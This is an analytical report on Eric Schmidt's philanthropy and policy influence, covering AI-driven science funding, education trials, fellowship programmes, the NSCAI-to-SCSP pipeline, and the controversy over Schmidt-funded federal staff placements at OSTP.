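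*Nature* published the work in May 2026. An update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that by then the team had tested its approach in primary human cells, which are closer to a patient's own than a laboratory cell line is. It also reports that Robin had proposed a second route using an experimental drug called KL001. Any treatment would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery*, 2026). Robin ran on o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, language models from early 2025, so the results probably understate what the same workflow could do with current models.

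In November 2025 Rodriques and White moved FutureHouse's commercial work and some of its staff into a for-profit company, Edison Scientific. They argued that charitable money should go to basic research and that investors should pay for sales and customer support. Edison has raised $70 million. The two organisations share an office but have separate governance, and FutureHouse can use Edison's technology. FutureHouse's main programme in 2026 is a postdoctoral fellowship that gives early-career scientists AI tools and academic advisers. The split is defensible, and Edison has promised a generous free tier, but private investors can now profit from technology that donors paid to develop when the risk was highest.

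### Software engineers and school mathematics

Scientists often write their own software without training, and it can be hard for others to run or repair. In January 2022 Schmidt Futures set up the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software to pay for professional engineers at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington (Schmidt Futures, 2022). GeekWire reported that each centre was to get $2 million a year for five years, or $40 million in all. Cambridge's engineers work on climate models, while the other centres cover a range of fields.

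Georgia Tech's $11 million grant pays for computing and for a lead engineer, three senior engineers and two junior ones, most of them from industry, according to the university's *New Software Center Director to Lead Next Wave of Scientific Discovery*. Schmidt Sciences now runs the institute. The results so far are mostly software and advice on good practice. Schmidt Sciences' *Scientific Outputs* lists, for example, the Washington centre's February 2026 account of how it adopted Pixi, a tool that helps other people reproduce the setup in which a program runs. The five years end around 2027, but software needs maintenance for much longer, so a good test will be whether the universities keep the engineers on.

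Schmidt Futures developed the Learning Engineering Virtual Institute (LEVI) with the Walton Family Foundation to double the rate at which low-income pupils in US middle schools learn mathematics, according to the University of Florida (2024). eSchool News' *Carnegie Learning Awarded LEVI Grant to Double the Rate of Middle School* (2023) gives the deadline as 2027 and names seven teams, including Khan Academy and Carnegie Mellon University. In 2022, only 13% of eighth-graders who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches were proficient in mathematics, compared with 38% of other eighth-graders, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials and is helping to evaluate LEVI.

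Florida's team is building ALTER-Math, in which pupils learn by teaching an AI agent. J-PAL's *A Large RCT of ALTER-Math* describes a planned trial in 50 schools with 7,500 pupils, half of them from low-income families. The researchers will assign whole schools at random and compare scores on Florida's state test after a 28-week programme. Carnegie Learning planned a trial of its own tool, MATHstream, in 30 to 35 schools during the 2026–27 school year, according to J-PAL's *Personalizing Math Instruction At Scale*.

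These trials have not yet shown whether either tool comes near the target, and the MATHstream results can't arrive before the 2027 year-end tests. Carnegie Learning's hypothesis is only that pupils who use MATHstream will do better than their peers, so the tool could succeed in its trial and still fall far short of LEVI's goal of doubling pupils' progress.

LEVI has also changed hands. The Learning Agency's *Supporting AI-Based Solutions to Double Math Learning* credits LEVI's creation to Renaissance Philanthropy and The Learning Agency, an education consultancy. But LEVI was already choosing teams in 2023, a year before the founding date usually given for Renaissance Philanthropy. Most likely, Renaissance Philanthropy, Kalil's new organisation, took over the project when he left Schmidt Futures.

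### Choosing young people

In November 2019 Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $1 billion to finding and supporting talented people around the world. It is unclear how much of this they have spent. The Schmidt Fund's total charitable spending from 2020 to 2024 was about $841 million, so the couple must have paid part of the $1 billion through other channels or still had some left to pay at the end of 2024.

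The benefits are even harder to measure, because these programmes choose people who were likely to do well anyway. Their alumni's success is therefore weak evidence of what the money added.

Schmidt Science Fellows, the oldest of the four main schemes, has paid new PhDs since 2018 to do postdoctoral research outside their original field. Schmidt Futures started it with the Rhodes Trust, the Oxford charity behind the Rhodes Scholarships, and the program had $25 million for its first three years. Schmidt Sciences now lists the fellows' papers among its own outputs.

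Rise, a joint venture of Schmidt Futures and the Rhodes Trust, looks for promising people aged 15 to 17 worldwide and offers them scholarships, mentoring and a residential programme.

The International Strategy Forum, for young people in foreign policy, was Schmidt Futures' own programme. It fits none of Schmidt Sciences' five areas, so it probably did not move there in the 2024 reorganisation.

The Quad Fellowship pays for graduate study in science and technology. The governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States announced it in September 2021, with 25 places a year for each country, and chose Schmidt Futures to run it. The Institute of International Education, a non-profit that manages many government exchange schemes, later took over.

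## Schmidt money and staff in US technology policy

Eric Schmidt has sought to influence US technology policy through groups that write recommendations and by funding experts who work inside federal agencies. Most of the groups depended on Schmidt himself or on the Schmidt Fund. Schmidt Futures played a larger role in funding the experts than in the groups, and that funding caused more controversy.

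### The China Strategy Group

Schmidt led the China Strategy Group, which formed in July 2020 to work on the hardest questions about technological competition with China, according to Qu's *US-China tech war*. Its 15 participants included Jared Cohen, who ran a Google technology incubator, Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By January 2021 the group's memo, "Asymmetric Competition", was circulating in the new Biden administration, according to Axios' *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021).

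The participants argued that China gains an advantage by playing under different rules, with corporate espionage, surveillance and a blurred line between companies and the state. They thought some separation of the two countries' technology sectors was both inevitable and preferable, because the alternative was a world in which China's undemocratic norms had won. They also wanted to avoid escalation, and they admitted that the open laboratories that encourage innovation are easier to spy on. Their main proposals were:

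- a national centre to analyse and forecast technology trends
- more resilient supply chains, with production at home and in allied countries
- better education and fewer immigration bottlenecks for skilled workers
- a reorganisation of the executive branch around technology
- new international bodies, including a "T-12" alliance of democracies and a finance corporation for technology.

The memo was not a Schmidt Futures product, because the participants wrote it in their private capacities, a point Axios added to its story after publication. The memo had an obvious route into government because Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of Fontaine's think tank, held a senior post on Biden's National Security Council. But the administration already favoured working through alliances, so a policy that matched the memo would be weak evidence that anyone had followed it.

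Schmidt Futures had its own technology policy team, the Plaintext Group. Unlike the memo, the team's work was a Schmidt Futures contribution to the debate.

### From the NSCAI to the SCSP

Congress created the NSCAI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, pointed out that besides Schmidt, the commission's members included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which compete for defence contracts. The commission at first refused to open its meetings and records, but EPIC sued and a court ordered it to open both.

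In its final report in 2021, the commission called for $40 billion to expand federal AI research and development. That September, it said its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, later told senators that Congress had passed many of the commission's recommendations. This is the best evidence that a body Schmidt led changed what the government did. However, Congress had asked the commission for advice, and both parties already wanted to compete with China, so some of these measures might have passed without it.

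Schmidt launched the SCSP on 5 October 2021, the month the commission dissolved. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) listed Bajraktari as chief executive and the commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, as a board member. The other board members were two former national security officials, Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, and a former Republican congressman, Mac Thornberry. The SCSP's model was a Cold War study project that Nelson Rockefeller launched and Henry Kissinger led. By December 2022, at least 13 other former commission staff worked at the SCSP, according to the Tech Transparency Project.

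The watchdog could not find the SCSP in the public non-profit registers of Virginia or the Internal Revenue Service, probably because it was a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund and did not file separately. SCSP biographies list the SCSP and Schmidt Futures as separate Schmidt initiatives. The open-government laws that EPIC used against the NSCAI do not cover private non-profits, so the public lost that means of oversight in the move from commission to think tank.

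The SCSP kept promoting the commission's ideas. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, written for a 2023 Senate forum on AI, asked Congress for $32 billion for non-defence AI research and for a national research resource to give academics and students data and computing power. Both proposals came from the NSCAI. Bajraktari also asked for more visas for skilled workers, a White House technology council under the vice-president, and an office to analyse global technology competition. The proposed office closely resembled the forecasting centre in the 2020 memo.

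In May 2024 the four senators who ran the forum endorsed the $32 billion as an annual target and credited the NSCAI with the figure. Their endorsement did not appropriate any money.

The Tech Transparency Project argues that groups Schmidt backs create an "illusion of consensus". The repeated proposals give this claim some support, since a reader could mistake the memo, the commission and the think tank for independent sources. But the SCSP has been open about continuing the commission's work, and senators could easily have made the connection.

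The SCSP was initially sceptical of regulation. Winters criticised it for a blog post that attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO", the fear of missing out, and "virtue signaling". By 2023 Bajraktari wanted existing regulators to focus on the most consequential uses of AI, and he accepted that a central authority might later deal with issues that cut across sectors. The SCSP's 2024 strategy, *Vision for Competitiveness*, called for a national effort to reach artificial general intelligence first. It recommended spending on the risks of misalignment and misuse but argued that those risks should not dominate the discussion.

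By 2026 the SCSP was hosting major events as well as making proposals. Bajraktari was still its president when he wrote *The Countdown is On* (2026). The SCSP's AI+ Expo in Washington that May was expected to draw more than 20,000 people, with Microsoft, Google and Meta exhibiting alongside the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation, according to George Washington University. Fortune (2025) reported that protesters outside the previous year's expo chanted "No tech for genocide" during Schmidt's keynote. The expo gives companies and officials an easy way to meet, but attendance figures can't show whether any agency bought or decided something differently as a result.

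### How outside money paid for federal staff

Federal agencies often struggle to hire scientists and engineers through the civil service. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them borrow people instead, on what officials call an IPA assignment. With FAS as the lender, the arrangement worked like this:

1. An agency identified an expert it wanted.
2. FAS took the person on as a fellow and paid the salary with money from its funders, including Schmidt Futures.
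3. The agency drew up an agreement covering the goals of the assignment, pay, supervision and conflict-of-interest rules.
4. The expert did government work for a limited time while remaining an employee of FAS.

Congress originally meant the law mainly to help state and local governments, often by lending them federal experts. Agencies soon began using it to bring people in, as Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) trace in *Governing by Assignment*, a Stanford law article. A 1978 amendment opened the programme to non-profits whose work concerns public management, but for-profit companies remained ineligible. Because Schmidt Futures was run by an LLC, it could not employ the experts itself, but it could give money to FAS, which could employ them.

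The *TTP Report* from the Campaign for Accountability, the Tech Transparency Project's parent organisation, calls this "a misuse of a government program". The charge rests more on the law's purpose than its wording. The eligibility rule restricts who may employ an assignee, and the critics cite no rule against a company donating to an eligible employer. Still, the donation gave Schmidt Futures a part in a programme that excluded companies like Schmidt Futures' operator.

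The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran the placements through its Day One Project, which it set up to develop policy ideas and recruit people for the next administration. The project's "Talent Hub" began in 2021, and FAS placed 10 fellows that year. It placed 52 in 2022, according to its *Annual Report 2022*.

Schmidt Futures described itself as just one of 20 contributors to the Talent Hub. Politico, which broke the story, put Schmidt Futures' share of the Day One Project's funding at under 30%, possibly a large share for a single donor among 20. Schmidt Futures also "led" the effort to establish the project, according to an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* cited by the Tech Transparency Project. Tom Kalil, Schmidt Futures' chief innovation officer, spoke at the launch and had an interview series on the project's website. In 2019 he had called the IPA programme "very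 underappreciated".

### Marc Aidinoff and the dispute at OSTP

The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Iowa senator Grassley, who later opened an inquiry, set out the sequence from Politico's reporting (Grassley 2023). In August 2021 an OSTP official wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff. He was to join OSTP as a Day One fellow, and the official had already contacted FAS. After six weeks as a fellow, he became OSTP's acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended.

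Schmidt Futures said that it had no control over specific appointments and that a neutral party distributed the pooled money. The email fits poorly with the claim about a neutral party, because an official had matched a particular donor to a particular person, but it doesn't disprove the claim about appointments. Aidinoff had already worked for Biden, so the administration had its own reasons to want him, and the Schmidt money may only have let him start sooner. Grassley found it unclear why the Department of Energy was arranging funding for someone at OSTP, and I can't see an obvious reason either.

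Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, told Politico that the legal team had noticed many staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures and had grown "increasingly concerned" about its influence, according to The Daily Beast. More than a dozen OSTP staff had been associates of Schmidt, and the office had tried to arrange for his foundation to pay some salaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*. OSTP had about 140 staff at the time, so Schmidt's associates made up very roughly one in eleven.

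Some of these connections were through the Broad Institute, whose board Schmidt chaired. Eric Lander, OSTP's director, was on leave from his post as head of the institute, and two other OSTP officials still worked there part-time, Winters noted. The lawyers sometimes intervened, as when they urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

According to Politico, Kalil worked at OSTP as an unpaid consultant in 2021 while Schmidt Futures was still paying him. OSTP was therefore taking advice from a senior employee of an organisation that was also helping to pay OSTP's staff.

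Wallace's warnings became mixed up with a separate complaint about bullying. Lander had demoted her from general counsel, and a White House investigation found her allegations about his conduct credible. Thomas (2022), in *Science Advisor Eric Lander Resigns in Disgrace*, reports that the investigators did not find the demotion procedurally improper but found that Lander had punished her in other ways, such as keeping her out of meetings. Lander resigned in February 2022. Wallace filed a formal complaint about the Schmidt connections in March, and Politico published its story on the 28th. The bullying findings support her credibility, but they concern Lander's treatment of staff and provide little evidence about Schmidt's influence.

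Schmidt Futures replied the same day with its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), which denied any undue influence and said that OSTP kept full control of hiring and policy. The statement added that Schmidt Futures' own staff "had no authority to make any policy decisions" and made none through OSTP, and that Politico had given no example to the contrary. The Daily Beast reported that the White House also defended its relationship with Schmidt.

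Wallace had evidence of money, jobs and regular contact, all of which amount to access. The point about examples is fair, though, because the published accounts of her complaint do not identify a decision that OSTP would have made differently without that access. The denial is also narrow, since an adviser can change a decision without authority to make it, usually by being present when others discuss it.

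### The count of 24 fellows and Grassley's inquiry

In December 2022 the Tech Transparency Project reported that FAS had placed at least 24 fellows in federal agencies, including the departments of Energy, Education, Agriculture and Transportation. It described the fellows as part of an effort by Schmidt to install allies across the government.

The count is sound, but the description goes well beyond the evidence. The number appears to include all 22 fellows then on the FAS list, plus two whose names FAS had removed. The watchdog had found no connection between Schmidt and one of those two.

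It documented direct ties for only a few people. One fellow, at the Department of Education, also advised Schmidt Futures and used the title "Schmidt Impact Fellow". Another worked for Schmidt Futures while posted to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. FAS took his name off its website within days of Politico's first story. The timing looks bad, although nobody has shown why FAS removed his name.

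The funding share gives another way to check the number. If Schmidt Futures paid just under 30% of every fellow's costs, its money equaled about seven of the 24 salaries. This average can mislead, because the Aidinoff email suggests that officials sometimes linked a donor's money to a named person. A donor who pays for seven chosen people may have more influence than one who pays a small part of everyone's salary.

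Grassley opened his inquiry on 10 January 2023. He gave OSTP until 24 January to provide a list of everyone there on an IPA assignment, the written agreements behind the assignments, and all communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures. He sent similar requests to a total of 10 departments, agencies and offices, according to *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter article from COSSA, a social science association. Democrats held the Senate majority, and COSSA doubted that the inquiry would get far.

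Grassley was right to ask for emails and assignment agreements. Unlike lists of names and funders, they could show whether a donor proposed a candidate, shaped a job description or discussed a pending policy with a fellow.

### Schmidt's AI investments

Schmidt's critics worry that he has both access to government and private investments. Grassley listed his reported stakes in Google; Abacus.AI, an AI company; SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology; and Rebellion Defense, a contractor that develops military AI. Winters also cited a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. When Schmidt joined the NSCAI, his financial disclosure was 38 pages long, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and the government withheld all of it from EPIC. The commission then recommended large increases in federal spending on AI.

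This conflict of interest doesn't require bad faith. Someone who sincerely expects AI to transform the economy will invest in it and also advise the government to spend more on it. The adviser profits whether or not the advice is right, and the public can't judge the size of the conflict without seeing the adviser's holdings. Alex Engler, then an AI policy specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Politico that Schmidt was trying to influence AI policy more than anyone else he could think of. Engler was more concerned that spending on the government's AI capacity had grown far faster than efforts to limit harmful uses. Winters made a similar complaint about the NSCAI, which praised privacy and accountability in its report but proposed few specific protections to Congress.

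Ordinary ethics rules deal poorly with this kind of conflict. Federal ethics law applies to people on IPA assignments and generally keeps officials out of matters affecting their own finances or their employer's. These fellows' employer was FAS, so a donor's share portfolio would not usually count, even if the donor's money paid their salaries.

Attempts to connect particular fellows to particular investments are less convincing. FAS placed a fellow at US Citizenship and Immigration Services to work on immigration and AI, and the Tech Transparency Project said that Rebellion Defense appeared to have contracts with the same agency, partly because an engineer recalled meeting some of the company's founders while working there. Even if the contracts existed, there is no evidence that the fellow was involved in them.

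Schmidt Futures funded a Day One initiative to rethink the Pentagon's budget process. Its planned outputs included lists of candidates for a reform commission and its staff. A donor who pays for such lists can affect who gets considered. The watchdog did not establish whether officials appointed any of the candidates.

The Day One Project also proposed a federal technology fund of $5 billion a year for 10 years. The plan resembled America's Frontier Fund, a venture fund led by Gilman Louie, who also chaired the FAS board. This overlap justifies close scrutiny, although the plan was only a proposal on a website.

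### The need for outside experts

Schmidt Futures argued that OSTP was "chronically underfunded" and that philanthropists had helped staff the government for more than 25 years. The Stanford article supports much of this. OSTP had 136 people on its staff list in October 2022 but reported only 46 full-time-equivalent positions for fiscal year 2023. In 2020, under Donald Trump, it had 25 career staff and political appointees and 46 people on other arrangements. OSTP therefore normally relied on temporary staff under both parties, and had done so before the dispute over Schmidt.

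IPA assignments became more common at OSTP, which had four people on them in 2020 and listed 32 assignments between January 2021 and August 2022. The increase was smaller than these figures suggest, because the first counts people at one point in time and the second covers 19 months. At least 14 of the 32 came from universities. At the National Science Foundation, which has long used such assignments, borrowed experts filled about one in eight full-time positions in 2022.

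Cui and colleagues argue that governing this way is "vastly superior to not governing at all". A university researcher may accept two years in Washington but refuse to give up a secure job, and an agency may need a statistician for only one project. I think they are right that the government needs these experts, but that doesn't settle who should pay them. A larger OSTP budget would pay for the same posts without a donor.

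The article also distinguishes between kinds of assignment that the political argument tends to treat as one. A borrowed statistician who evaluates a programme raises few concerns, but a borrowed official who runs an office or distributes grants raises more. Aidinoff's move from fellow to acting chief of staff shows how quickly the first kind of assignment can become the second. Cui and colleagues recommend that department heads approve certain assignments and that agencies publish more about the senior ones.
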